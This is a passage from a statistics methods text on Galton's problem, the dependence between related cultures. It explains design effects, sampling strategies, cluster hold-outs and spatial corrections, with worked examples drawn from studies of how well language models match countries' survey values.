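Language links cultures more reliably than geography does on all four measures. A researcher who corrected only for geography would miss most of the dependence in survival values and perhaps all of it in tightness.

The percentages are rough. The 20% and 80% for survival values don't show that nothing is left for a country's own history, because a higher estimate of one share can often be offset by a lower estimate of the other. The intervals around such shares can also be very wide. In the reanalysis of older studies, the linguistic share for confidence in institutions had a median of 7% and a 95% interval from 0 to 53%. For women's participation in the labour force, the median was 89% and the interval was 63% to 98%.

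The answer also depends on which countries are in the sample. *Deep cultural ancestry and human development indicators across nation states* used a similar split on 44 Eurasian countries and found that geography mattered more than ancestry for human development. Claessens and colleagues studied more than 160 nations from all continents and found strong signals of both. A Eurasian sample leaves out the settler societies of the Americas and Oceania, which are the best cases for separating ancestry from geography because their closest linguistic relatives are often far away.

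Multiplying a share by the proximity of two countries gives the correlation it implies between them. With a linguistic share of 80% and the proximity of 0.68 from the invented example, language alone gives Belgium and the Netherlands a correlation of 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.54. This correlation affects how much the dependence weakens a study.

### Raw scores and residuals

All the shares in the table are for raw values. The residuals from a regression can show much less dependence than the raw values, or more, so the relevant test is on the residuals.

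Suppose a model's alignment scores for A, B, C and D are 64, 60, 58 and 58. Moran's *I* for these scores is 0.33, well above the −0.33 expected by chance, so neighbours look alike. Now regress alignment on wealth. The best line adds one point of alignment per point of wealth and predicts 63, 61, 57 and 59. The residuals are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and their *I* is −1. Neighbours had similar alignment only because they had similar wealth, so nothing remains for a correction to fix. (Four countries are far too few for a real test, and software for residuals adjusts the expected value slightly because fitting the line already constrains them.)

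The reverse also happens. If a group of poor countries shares a language that the model handles well, the effects of low wealth and language may cancel out, so the group's raw scores look unremarkable. Once the regression removes the effect of wealth, the group's residuals are all positive.

Bromham and colleagues looked at residuals in this way for 50 states. They regressed eight cultural traits on two measures of parasite load, with and without terms for relatedness and distance. The terms improved the fit for seven traits but worsened it for authoritarianism, so that particular language hierarchy and map described poorly what the regression had left unexplained for that trait. Bromham and colleagues report that relatedness and distance account for 2% to 26% of the variation, but these figures come from a ratio of log-likelihoods, which changes with the units of the trait, so they are not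 comparable with the variance shares above.

A nonsignificant Moran test on the residuals is limited evidence that they are independent. The test can detect only the ties specified in its weight matrix, and with a few dozen countries it will often miss moderate ones. For example, if Estonia and Kazakhstan had nearly identical residuals, a test based on language would not detect the similarity.

### What the dependence costs

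The cost is easiest to see when countries fall into clusters of equal size *m*, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two countries in the same cluster and none between clusters. The variance of the mean over *n* countries is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the amount by which dependence multiplies the variance. With *m* = 2, this is the formula for the two television viewers in one household. The effective sample size is *n* divided by the design effect. For 60 countries in 10 clusters of 6, with $\rho$ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4. Their mean is as precise as a mean over 15 independent countries, and its standard error is twice what the usual formula gives.

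A correlation suffers less. To compute one, a researcher multiplies each country's deviation in wealth by its deviation in alignment and averages the products. If wealth and alignment are unrelated, the products of two countries in one cluster correlate at $\rho_x\rho_y$, where $\rho_x$ is the within-cluster correlation for wealth and $\rho_y$ the one for alignment. The design effect is therefore about

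$$1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y$$

With an intraclass correlation of 0.6 for both variables, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.36 = 2.8, and the effective sample size is 60/2.8 = 21.4. If the study found a correlation of 0.35 and the 60 countries were independent, the p-value would be about 0.006 and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.11 to 0.55. With an effective sample size of 21.4, the p-value is about 0.12 and the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.68.

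Some predictors do not vary within clusters. A yes-or-no rating for "Western" and the empire that once ruled a region are both nearly constant in this way. For a fully constant predictor, $\rho_x$ = 1, the design effect returns to 4, and the p-value is about 0.20. If a predictor is unrelated among neighbours ($\rho_x$ = 0), clustering does not reduce the effective sample size, however strongly alignment clusters.

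| Within-cluster correlation (predictor, alignment) | Design effect | Effective sample size | p-value for r = 0.35 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.6 | 1.0 | 60 | 0.006 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.8 | 33.3 | 0.045 | 0.01 to 0.62 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 2.8 | 21.4 | 0.12 | −0.09 to 0.68 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 4.2 | 14.3 | 0.21 | −0.21 to 0.74 |
| 1 and 0.6 | 4.0 | 15 | 0.20 | −0.20 to 0.73 |

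Ten clusters are too few to estimate a within-cluster correlation precisely. In the table, the result is barely significant at the 5% level if the correlation is 0.4, and it is not significant if the correlation is 0.6. Researchers should report the range instead of choosing the value that suits the paper.

### Where the correlation formula comes from

The idea goes back to Clifford, Richardson and Hemon (1989), who kept the ordinary correlation coefficient in *Assessing the Significance of the Correlation between Two Spatial Processes* but replaced the number of observations in its test with an effective sample size. The calculation, set out by Osorio, Vallejos and Cuevas (2016) in *SpatialPack*, groups all pairs of places by distance, estimates each variable's covariance between places in each group, multiplies the two covariances, and adds up the products over all pairs. Dividing this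 sum by $n^2$ and by the two variables' variances gives the approximate variance of the correlation when the variables are unrelated.

The cluster formula follows in two lines. Each of the *n* countries paired with itself contributes 1, and each of the *n*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs within clusters contributes $\rho_x\rho_y$. The sum divided by $n^2$ is

$$\frac{n+n(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}{n^2}=\frac{1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}{n}$$

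which is the variance for independent countries times the design effect. Because the derivation assumes unrelated variables, it suits the p-value better than the confidence interval, which is only a guide.

Dutilleul (1993), in *Modifying the t-test for assessing the correlation between 2 spatial processes*, refined the approximation. In the notation of Osorio and colleagues, the effective sample size is

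$$\hat M=1+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B\Sigma_X)\,\mathrm{tr}(B\Sigma_Y)}{\mathrm{tr}(B\Sigma_X B\Sigma_Y)}$$

$\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ hold the covariances between every pair of countries for each variable, *B* is a matrix that subtracts the mean, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula gives 21.6 for the worked example, where the short version gives 21.4, and 15.0 for the predictor that is constant within clusters, so the short version approximates it well.

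The short formula is less accurate when clusters differ in size, as cultural clusters do. Suppose 24 of the 60 countries are in one cluster and the other 36 are in nine clusters of 4, with both correlations still at 0.6. There are still 10 clusters with an average size of 6, so the short formula still gives 21.4, while Dutilleul's version gives 17.1. The effective sample size for the mean drops more, from 15 to 7.9, because one tradition now supplies 40% of the countries.

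Dutilleul's formula also removes the need to draw clusters. A researcher can fill $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ with the correlations implied by the proximity matrices, multiplying each proximity by the share of variance it explains. Osorio and colleagues' software is more restricted. It requires two coordinates per observation and sorts pairs of observations into 13 distance classes by default, so it handles geography but not a language tree. It also treats the coordinates as points on a plane. Given latitudes and longitudes, it would put Fiji and Samoa at opposite ends of the world, because the 180th meridian runs between them.

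### Why there is no effective number of cultures

No single count of independent cultures suits every study of the same countries, because the count depends on the statistic and the variables. In the worked example, the same 60 countries counted as 15 independent ones for a mean, 21.4 for one correlation and 60 for another. *Understanding Spatial Associations*, a teaching module on spatial statistics, accordingly gives separate equations for one variable and for a pair.

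The effective sample size also depends on the variable. If we ignore geography and assume that the countries in each of the 10 clusters share a single language, their linguistic proximity is 1. The approximate linguistic shares from the 2023 estimates then give a within-cluster correlation of 0.5 for traditional values and 0.8 for survival values. For estimating a mean, the 60 countries are worth about 17 independent countries for traditional values and 12 for survival values.

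Lee (2017) illustrates this with maps. The same *n* values can be arranged across *n* places in *n*! ways. The mean and variance are the same in every arrangement, but each arrangement has its own effective sample size. The wealth scores of A, B, C and D are a small example, since the same four numbers give three values of Moran's *I*.

The effective number can even exceed the actual number of countries. This happens when a predictor varies only within clusters, so that every cluster has the same average. An example is whether a country is richer or poorer than its closest relatives. The within-cluster correlation of such a predictor is negative, −1/(*m* − 1), or −0.2 for clusters of 6. The design effect is then 1 − 5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.4, and the 60 countries give as much precision as 150 independent ones. Related countries make good comparisons because they are alike in so many other ways.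 The similarity among Spanish-speaking countries therefore helps a study that compares them with one another, although it weakens a comparison between them and the rest of the world.

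## Choosing cultures that are less related

The oldest remedy for Galton's problem is to leave out cultures that are related to others in the sample. For example, a study that includes Morocco would omit Tunisia. If the remaining cultures are unrelated, ordinary statistics apply to them. The drawback is a smaller sample, and anthropologists spent much of the 1960s working out how much smaller it has to be.

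### Naroll's sifting rules

In 1961, Naroll tried the remedy on two arcs, chains of neighbouring peoples along overland routes by which customs could have spread. The question was whether societies with marked social classes also have complex political systems. The sifting test has four steps:

1. Put the societies in order along the arc and note each one's type, such as "stratified, with complex politics".
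2. Measure the distance from each society to the next one of the same type.
3. Plot the distances. Naroll found two peaks, one for neighbours that may have copied each other and one for societies far enough apart to have reached the type separately.
4. Strike out every repetition that lies closer than the second peak, and compute the association from the rest.

Suppose the second peak is at 1,000 km. If three stratified peoples live 100 km apart and a fourth lives 1,500 km beyond them, the sift counts them as two cases instead of four.

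Naroll's cluster test keeps all the societies and compares "hits", where two traits go together as the theory predicts, with "misses", where they don't. If customs spread regardless of whether they fit together, misses should cluster geographically as much as hits. In Naroll's data the hits clustered more, which suggests that the traits support each other even though they also spread together.

By 1965 Naroll had five such methods, some devised with the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade. Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, applied several of them to a list of 186 societies ordered so that each is next to its closest relatives. Farming and political organisation above the local community correlated at 0.46. But neighbouring societies on the list also tended to be alike in each trait, with correlations of 0.35 for farming and 0.32 for political organisation. A test of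 whether history or function better explained the association favoured neither.

In a 2002 note to the online edition, White reported that the average correlation between farming and political organisation rose to 0.53 in subsamples of societies spaced far apart on the list. Related societies had therefore weakened the association. Such duplicates can lower a correlation as well as raise it, though critics often assume they raise it.

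### The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample

Murdock and White wanted one list of societies that all researchers could use, so that they could combine their results. They started from more than 1,250 societies and grouped neighbours with nearly identical cultures into clusters. They then combined the clusters into 200 "sampling provinces", whose members were less alike but still similar enough to suggest historical ties. They generally took one society from each province, usually the one ethnographers had described best. They dropped 2 provinces that lacked a datable local community and 14 that resembled another province too closely, and they split 2 others in half, which left 186 societies.

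They also left out eight colonial powers, including the English, French, Spaniards and Portuguese, because they assumed that these powers had influenced the cultures of the peoples they governed. A study of AI values can hardly leave out Britain or Spain, but it can check whether a result holds without them.

The selection reduced the dependence between societies. Murdock and White scored pairs of societies from 0 (alike) to 8 (different) on language, economy, political organisation and rules of descent. Random pairs averaged 5.80. Neighbours on their list averaged 4.18, compared with 3.28 for neighbours among 220 societies in an older archive, the Human Relations Area Files. By this measure, the similarity between neighbours beyond that of random pairs was a little over a third lower in the new sample.

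To find out how far the remaining similarity reached, they compared societies two places apart on the list, then three, and so on.

| Trait | Average difference, neighbours (0 to 2) | Average difference, random pairs | Places apart at which pairs first look random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political organisation | 0.84 | 1.06 | 3 |
| Economy | 0.87 | 1.32 | 4 |
| Language | 1.37 | 1.94 | 9 |
| Rules of descent | 1.10 | 1.48 | 10 |

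The patches of similar societies were three to ten societies long. Murdock and White concluded that a sample free of historical influence could contain no more than about 20 societies, which they considered too few for reliable correlations.

A common rule of thumb divides the number of societies, 186, by the square root of the patch size, which gives roughly 58 effective cases for patches of ten and 107 for patches of three. These estimates are very rough because they depend on correlations within patches that nobody measured (0.24 and 0.37, by the design-effect formula for a mean). If the societies in each patch were identical, there would be 19 and 62 effective cases.

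In *Does Mr. Galton Still Have a Problem?* (2001 conference paper, published in a journal in 2004), Eff applied Moran's *I* to 1,700 variables coded for the sample. At the 10% significance level, 44% of the variables clustered in space and 43% by language, where chance alone would produce about 10%. Spatial clustering varied greatly by topic, appearing in 91% of the variables on food production but only 12% of those on parental acceptance and control. Of the 44 variables on traits that parents instil in children, which are the closest match to a values survey, 45% clustered in space and 55% by language.

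Eff also predicted women's contribution to food production from ten other variables. The residuals still clustered by language (p = 0.01) and, less clearly, by distance (p = 0.065). So researchers need to test for Galton's problem even in a sample that two experts built to avoid it, and more so in a convenience sample of countries.

Researchers can't use the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample as a benchmark for AI, because it describes the past. In an online edition, *D-PLACE dataset derived from Murdock and White 1969 'Standard Cross-Cultural Sample'* (Murdock and White, 2025), 89% of the data points date from 1950 or earlier. The sample's list of provinces is still useful for spotting gaps in a modern survey.

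### What thinning costs

A study with 20 independent societies detects a true correlation of 0.3 only about a quarter of the time. Thinning also discards real information, because relatives are rarely exact copies. In the earlier example of 60 countries in 10 clusters of 6, with a within-cluster correlation of 0.6 for both variables, a researcher could keep one, two, three or all six countries per cluster:

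| Countries kept per cluster | Total | Effective number for a mean | Effective number for a correlation | Correlation needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 20 | 12.5 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 30 | 13.6 | 17.4 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 60 | 15 | 21.4 | 0.43 |

Keeping only one country per cluster discards more than half the information about a correlation. Thinning the sample this way therefore makes most sense when each country costs money, for instance for translations or interviews, because a second country from a cluster adds less information than the first country from a new one. When the data already exist, as with the WVS, it is usually better to keep every country and model how they are related.

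Thinned samples are still a useful check because they don't require a model of the ties between countries. A researcher can draw one country at random from each cluster, compute the correlation, and repeat this a thousand times. If the median correlation is close to the correlation across all countries, the large clusters are not producing the result. But repeating the draw does not add evidence, since each sample still contains only ten countries.

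### Picking languages and countries for a benchmark

Language technology has a similar problem, since nobody can test a model in every language. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audits 51 multilingual benchmarks. Of the 219 languages in them, 83 are Indo-European and none belongs to the Oceanic branch, which includes Samoan and Fijian. A longer list of languages isn't necessarily more varied. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) notes that the 36 languages in XM3600, an image-captioning benchmark, are much less diverse than those in smaller collections.

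Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, compared ways of choosing languages. They measured the distance between languages using a database of grammatical features, such as whether a language has definite articles, and wrote two selection procedures. Both start with the language farthest from all others, then add the language farthest from that one. After that, MaxSum adds the language with the largest total distance to those already chosen, and MaxMin adds the language whose nearest chosen neighbour is farthest away.

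The choice between MaxSum and MaxMin also matters when selecting countries. Suppose a sample already contains Japan and Mexico, and the next country will be either Colombia or Kenya. In this invented example, Colombia is 1.0 from Japan and 0.1 from Mexico, while Kenya is 0.5 from both. MaxSum picks Colombia because its total distance is 1.1, compared with 1.0 for Kenya. MaxMin picks Kenya because Colombia is only 0.1 from Mexico. MaxSum is therefore suited to finding extreme cases, while MaxMin helps keep cases independent.

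Ploeger and colleagues then scored language models on sorting Bible verses by topic in 1,506 languages and checked how well samples of 20 languages predicted the average score across all of them.

| Model | All 1,506 languages | 20 most-used languages | MaxMin | MaxSum | Random by genus (mean of 10 draws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 13.7 | 39.7 | 13.7 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| XLM-R Base | 11.0 | 56.8 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
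| XLM-R Large | 10.1 | 59.7 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 10.3 |
| Glot500-m | 14.4 | 54.6 | 13.9 | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The languages that researchers use most often gave scores three to six times too high. Much of that error probably comes from the amount of training text in those languages, not from their grammar. The last column shows a random sample spread over genera (groups of closely related languages), much as Murdock and White spread theirs over provinces. Compared with MaxMin's score, its average was much closer to the true score for the two XLM-R models and somewhat further from it for mBERT and Glot500-m, although a single random draw can easily miss by three points.

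Ploeger and colleagues object to sampling by language family because about 32% of languages are grammatically closest to a language in another family. This objection is weaker for values. Turkish and Japanese grammar are similar in many ways, but that is weak evidence that Turks and Japanese inherited the same views on divorce. A value benchmark needs distances based on descent, contact and shared institutions, and both procedures work with any table of distances.

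A researcher can group the surveyed countries by language branch, region and former empire, and fix the groups before looking at any alignment score. For an average over cultures, picking a random country from each group is better than MaxMin, which favours outliers. Spreading countries over continents isn't enough. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) selected 14 WVS countries "across various continents", including Morocco, Tunisia and Jordan; Bolivia and Uruguay; Russia and Serbia; and the United States, Australia and New Zealand. If each of those sets counts as one cluster, the 14 countries form only 8 clusters.

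No selection rule can add cultures that the survey missed. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 WVS countries, but only 8 are African, and 4 of those are on the Mediterranean coast. The other four are Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, none of which is French-speaking or Portuguese-speaking. Sub-Saharan Africa makes up 15% of Murdock and White's sample but 6% of these countries. A researcher could give the four more weight, but the average would then depend heavily on four surveys and would still contain nothing about Senegal or Angola. Narrowing the claim to the regions that the survey covers is more honest.

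### Holding out a whole cluster

When a study holds out one country at a time, the training data still includes culturally related countries, so a model tested on Jordan may do well simply because it learned from Egyptian data. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on examples from a single Arab country improved results for other Arab countries by 2 to 5% on average.

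Even so, holding out a country is much better than mixing all the data. *GENDIS* (2026) trained classifiers on gender-related YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. When all three countries contributed training data, scores were within two points of those from training on each country separately. Scores fell far more when one country was left out, especially when that country was India. Some studies hold out no countries. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) trained on answers from 12 WVS countries and tested on new questions from the same 12, so its results cannot show how a model would do in a country outside the training data.

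Cao and colleagues came closest to a cluster test. They fine-tuned seven models to predict what share of a country's respondents would choose each answer to a World Values Survey question. They tested the models on the eight African countries and on eleven middle-income countries from several continents. On questions used in training, all seven models did worse on the African countries, by 0.009 to 0.052 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

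Most of the similarity had little to do with the particular country. For the African countries, one version of Llama 3 scored 0.650 before fine-tuning and 0.881 after. When the researchers put a random country's name in the prompt, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.826. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from learning how people in general answer. Using the correct country's name added 0.055 for the African countries and 0.057 for the scattered ones. In all seven models, it added slightly less for the African countries than for the scattered ones.

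That is a small penalty, but Africa does not form a single cultural cluster. Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia have close relatives in Jordan, Iraq and Lebanon, which stayed in the training data. A stricter test would hold out every Arabic-speaking country at once. Relatedness across continents may also explain a result that *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) describes as a mild inconsistency, in which training on other continents generally improved a model's match with Oceania. In the WVS, Oceania consists of Australia and New Zealand, whose closest relatives are in Europe and North America.

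A full evaluation holds out each cluster in turn and averages the errors, weighting clusters equally. It should also hold out random sets of countries of the same size as the clusters. The difference between the two errors shows how much the model relies on related countries. Each held-out cluster counts as one test, however many countries it contains.

The same procedure works for a finding such as the correlation between wealth and alignment. A researcher recomputes the correlation without each of the *G* clusters in turn and combines the results $r_{(g)}$ into a standard error, known as the jackknife:

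$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g}\bigl(r_{(g)}-\bar r\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the *G* results. Suppose the correlation across all countries is 0.27, and leaving out each of five clusters in turn gives 0.30, 0.32, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.08. The standard error is 0.18, so the correlation is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Five clusters are very few for this formula. The individual results are more informative than the standard error here, because they show that leaving out the fifth cluster removes most of the correlation.

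### Whether a country is a culture

To choose less related cultures, a researcher must first know what counts as one case. Murdock and White tied each society to a local community and a date, so that the customs they compared had existed together. But a village may not represent a nation. Murdock and Morrow (1970) warned in *Subsistence Economy and Supportive Practices* that their codes might not hold for the larger society, especially for complex societies such as the Chinese, Egyptians and Russians.

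AI studies have the opposite problem, because a national figure can hide large differences. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) acknowledges that reducing survey data to one answer per country "compresses within-country disagreement into a single label". Differences can be larger within a country than between two countries. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) gives scores for a small Llama model on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge that covers 16 countries and regions. With English questions, the model scored 55 for Indonesia and 38 for West Java, an Indonesian province, but 53 for Spain and 58 for Mexico. Even a single people may be too broad a unit. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) distinguishes between Igbo customs in two Nigerian states, Imo and Ebonyi.

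*Carefully Considering Culture* tested whether ethnic diversity within a country affects how well models reproduce its people's shared answers. It compared five countries with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan and Greece, with five diverse ones. How closely the models' consensus answers matched people's did not differ significantly between the groups. But on questions about happiness, for the less diverse countries, models agreed with each other far less than people did, while for the diverse countries they agreed only slightly less. However, three of the five diverse countries are Colombia, Mexico and Peru, so this difference could reflect Spanish-speaking Latin America instead of diversity.

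Language could replace country as the unit of analysis. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) treated a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane. For Portuguese, this merges Portugal and Brazil, whose values follow distinct patterns, so they also scored the two countries separately. They tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values better. This held for Google's Gemma models in all four languages tested, but not for OpenAI's models outside English. The OpenAI results refute the rule that better language skills always bring better cultural fit, but four related European languages are too few to show that the Gemma pattern holds worldwide.

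Murdock and White's list includes peoples who live in more than one country, such as the Kurds, Basques and Sami. In the WVS's national averages, each people's answers are split between countries and mixed with those of other residents. The survey records the language that respondents speak at home, so researchers could use it to assemble samples of some of these peoples. But a group that makes up 5% of a sample of 1,200 has only 60 respondents, which raises the margin of error for a percentage from about 3 points to about 13.

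Using smaller units also brings back Galton's problem. Splitting India into twenty language groups would describe Indians better and add nineteen data points to a regression. But the groups share a state, a school system and much of their history, so the researcher would have to treat them as one cluster.

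## Correcting for diffusion between neighbours

Researchers who keep related countries in the sample have to adjust their analysis, but most do not. Claessens and colleagues checked 100 highly cited articles with cross-national analyses. Of the articles on economic development, 42% included at least one analysis that controlled for ties between nations, compared with 8% of those on cultural values. The simplest controls add one or two variables to an ordinary regression, while the most complete ones model how similarity between countries declines with distance.

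The four invented countries from the Moran's *I* example, with new alignment scores, show how each method affects an estimate. The neighbours in each pair are now 500 km apart, and the two pairs are on opposite sides of the world.

| Country | Wealth | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 62 |
| B | 6 | 61 |
| C | 2 | 57 |
| D | 4 | 58 |

An ordinary regression finds that alignment rises by 0.9 points per point of wealth. This figure combines a comparison between the pairs of neighbours with a comparison within them. The two pairs have average wealth of 7 and 3 and average alignment of 61.5 and 57.5, so the slope between pairs is 1. Within each pair, the richer country has 2 more points of wealth and 1 more point of alignment, so the slope is 0.5. If neighbours borrow from each other, the comparison between pairs is only one piece of evidence, and any other difference between the two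 regions could explain it. Most corrections give this comparison less weight, though they differ in how much less.

### Latitude, continents and a 2,000 km radius

The simplest correction adds each country's latitude, or its distance from the equator, to the regression. It assumes that whatever neighbours share changes steadily from the tropics to the poles. If A and B are at 50° north and C and D are on the equator, latitude separates the pairs and the slope falls to 0.5. If all four are at the same latitude, the slope stays at 0.9. Madrid, Ankara and Beijing are all within a degree of 40° north, so a control for latitude treats them as being in the same place. Claessens and colleagues accept latitude as a control for climate and disease but not for ties between nations.

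Continent fixed effects give every continent its own intercept:

$$y_i=\alpha_{c(i)}+\beta x_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the alignment score of country *i*, $x_i$ is its wealth, and $\alpha_{c(i)}$ is the intercept of its continent. The regression then compares countries only with others on the same continent. If each pair is a continent, the slope is 0.5.

Continent fixed effects assume that countries on the same continent are equally related and that countries on different continents are unrelated. They therefore treat Jordan as related to Japan but not to nearby Egypt. Dependence also remains within Europe, because Belgium resembles the Netherlands more than it resembles Greece. Fixed effects discard a lot of data too. Oceania, for instance, contributes only the comparison between Australia and New Zealand. A yes-or-no rating for "Western" hardly varies within most continents, so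 little evidence about it would remain.

A third control is the average of the predictor among all countries within 2,000 km. The regression then tests whether a country that is rich for its neighbourhood has a higher alignment score. If the average includes the country itself, the slope in the example is 0.5. If it covers only the neighbours, the slope is 0.75, and the neighbours' wealth has a coefficient of 0.25. The method assumes that average wealth captures everything relevant about a neighbourhood, and that all countries within 2,000 km matter equally while those farther away don't matter at all. It also fails for isolated countries such as New Zealand, which has no neighbour in the survey because Wellington is about 2,300 km from Canberra. Where wealth changes gradually across a region, a country's wealth is close to its neighbourhood's average, which makes the slope very imprecise.

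### Conley standard errors

The economist Timothy Conley proposed a different kind of correction in 1999. It leaves the slope at 0.9 and changes only the standard error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j K(d_{ij})\,\tilde x_i\hat u_i\,\tilde x_j\hat u_j}{\left(\sum_i \tilde x_i^2\right)^2}$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is a country's wealth minus the mean, $\hat u_i$ is its residual, and $K(d_{ij})$ is a weight that depends on the distance between countries *i* and *j*. The simplest weight is 1 up to a cutoff distance and 0 beyond it. With only the *i* = *j* pairs, the formula would give the usual standard error that allows for unequal variances. The terms for pairs of different countries are positive when neighbours have similar wealth and similar residuals, so the interval widens. For the earlier 60 countries in clusters of 6, with correlations of 0.6 for both variables, an ideal correction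 would multiply the standard error by √2.8, or about 1.7.

The researcher has to choose the cutoff. If it is too short, the formula misses real ties, but a very long cutoff is no safer. If the cutoff covers the whole world, every weight is 1 and the top of the fraction becomes the square of $\sum\tilde x_i\hat u_i$. Least squares always makes that sum zero, so the standard error is zero too. Claessens and colleagues therefore tried a range of cutoffs and kept the one that gave the largest standard error. They also ran a version that used genetic distance instead of kilometres.

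Conley standard errors are reliable only if dependence becomes negligible over distances much shorter than the span of the data. They fail when similarity extends across continents, because no cutoff is then both long enough to capture it and short enough for reliable estimation. They also don't correct a biased slope. If a shared regional history produced the gap between the pairs, the interval is wider but still centred on 0.9.

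### Network autocorrelation

Anthropologists developed a regression in which a society's neighbours help to predict it. Dow, Burton, White and colleagues set it out in *Galton's problem as network autocorrelation* (1984):

$$y=\rho Wy+X\beta+\varepsilon$$

*W* is a proximity matrix with zeros on the diagonal, usually rescaled so each row sums to 1. *Wy* is then a weighted average of the other societies' outcomes, and ρ measures how strongly a society's outcome follows that average. *X* contains the predictors. In the four-country example, *Wy* for A is B's score of 61. The invented data fit the equation exactly, with ρ = 1/3 and β = 2/3.

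Here β is only the direct effect. If A becomes one point richer, its alignment rises by 2/3. B's alignment then rises by a third of that, which raises A's again, and so on. A's total rise is (2/3)/(1 − 1/9) = 0.75, and B's is a third of that, 0.25. The regression that controlled for neighbours' wealth gave the same figures because it estimates the end result of this process.

*Wy* can't go into an ordinary regression because influence runs both ways. Suppose there are two neighbours and no predictors:

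$$y_1=\rho y_2+\varepsilon_1,\qquad y_2=\rho y_1+\varepsilon_2$$

Solving for the second country gives

$$y_2=\frac{\varepsilon_2+\rho\varepsilon_1}{1-\rho^2}$$

so $y_2$ contains the first country's own error, $\varepsilon_1$. An ordinary regression of $y_1$ on $y_2$ credits the neighbour with similarity that the first country caused. Across many such pairs it estimates 2ρ/(1 + ρ²) instead of ρ. When the true ρ is 0.3, the estimate is 0.55.

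Two-stage least squares avoids this by replacing *Wy* with a prediction that doesn't contain the country's own error:

1. Regress *Wy* on the countries' own predictors, *X*, and on their neighbours' predictors, *WX*. Keep the predicted values.
2. Regress *y* on those predicted values and on *X*, with standard errors that allow for the first stage.

The method requires that neighbours' wealth predicts neighbours' alignment well, and that it affects a country's own alignment only through the neighbours' alignment. The second assumption is doubtful for AI studies. Germany's wealth funds a lot of German-language text on the web, and a model trained on this text may match Austrians better whether or not it matches Germans better.

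The parameter ρ is also awkward to interpret for alignment scores. Customs and values can spread from one society to the next, but researchers calculate the scores, so Belgium can't pass its score on to the Netherlands. It may be more sensible to put the dependence in the errors, with $y=X\beta+u$ and $u=\rho Wu+\varepsilon$, so that neighbours share whatever the predictors leave out.

Dow extended the method to several networks in *Galton's Problem as multiple network autocorrelation effects* (2007). With matrices for distance, language and religion the equation becomes

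$$y=\rho_DW_Dy+\rho_LW_Ly+\rho_RW_Ry+X\beta+\varepsilon$$

and the first stage uses the neighbours' predictors from all three networks. The drawback is that the networks overlap. Spain and Portugal are close in all three, so 65 countries may not be enough to estimate three separate ρ's. An alternative is to combine the matrices into one, for example half distance, a third language and a sixth religion, and try different mixtures. Choosing the mixture that fits best is reasonable, but choosing the one that makes wealth significant is not. Eff and Dow (2009) wrote a primer with code for the statistical language R, *How to Deal with Missing Data and Galton's Problem in Cross-Cultural Survey Research*.

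This kind of correction can strengthen a result. One hypothesis was that gambling is more common in societies with commercial money and large socioeconomic differences, and rarer among nomadic herders. Ordinary tests on 60 societies found no support for it, but the 1984 analysis found a significant effect of socioeconomic differences once it allowed for autocorrelation.

If each row of *W* adds up to 1, New Zealand's distant neighbours together get as much weight as Belgium's close ones. This builds in the assumption that isolated countries follow their neighbours as closely as countries with nearby neighbours do.

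### A Gaussian process over distance

A Gaussian process treats each country's departure from the regression line as partly a smooth surface over the map:

$$y_i=\alpha+\beta x_i+g_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The $\varepsilon_i$ are independent. The $g_i$ are random effects, and the covariance between two of them falls with the distance *d* between the countries:

$$k(d)=\eta^2\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

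The variance η² determines how large the smooth departures are, and the length scale ℓ determines how far they reach. Dividing *k*(*d*) by η² gives a correlation. With ℓ = 2,000 km, a country's correlations with three others 500, 2,000 and 8,000 km away are exp(−0.031) = 0.97, exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(−8) = 0.0003. The two nearer countries therefore provide a lot of information about the first country, and the farthest provides almost none.

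Researchers usually estimate the length scale, ℓ, from the data. Claessens and colleagues estimated correlations at 1,000 km of 0.42 for economic growth and 0.96 for traditional values, which imply length scales of about 760 and 3,500 km.

| Length scale ℓ | 500 km | 2,000 km | 8,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 km (economic growth) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 km | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 3,500 km (traditional values) | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

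Countries 2,000 km apart are almost unrelated in growth but still very similar in traditional values, so a single fixed radius can't suit both variables.

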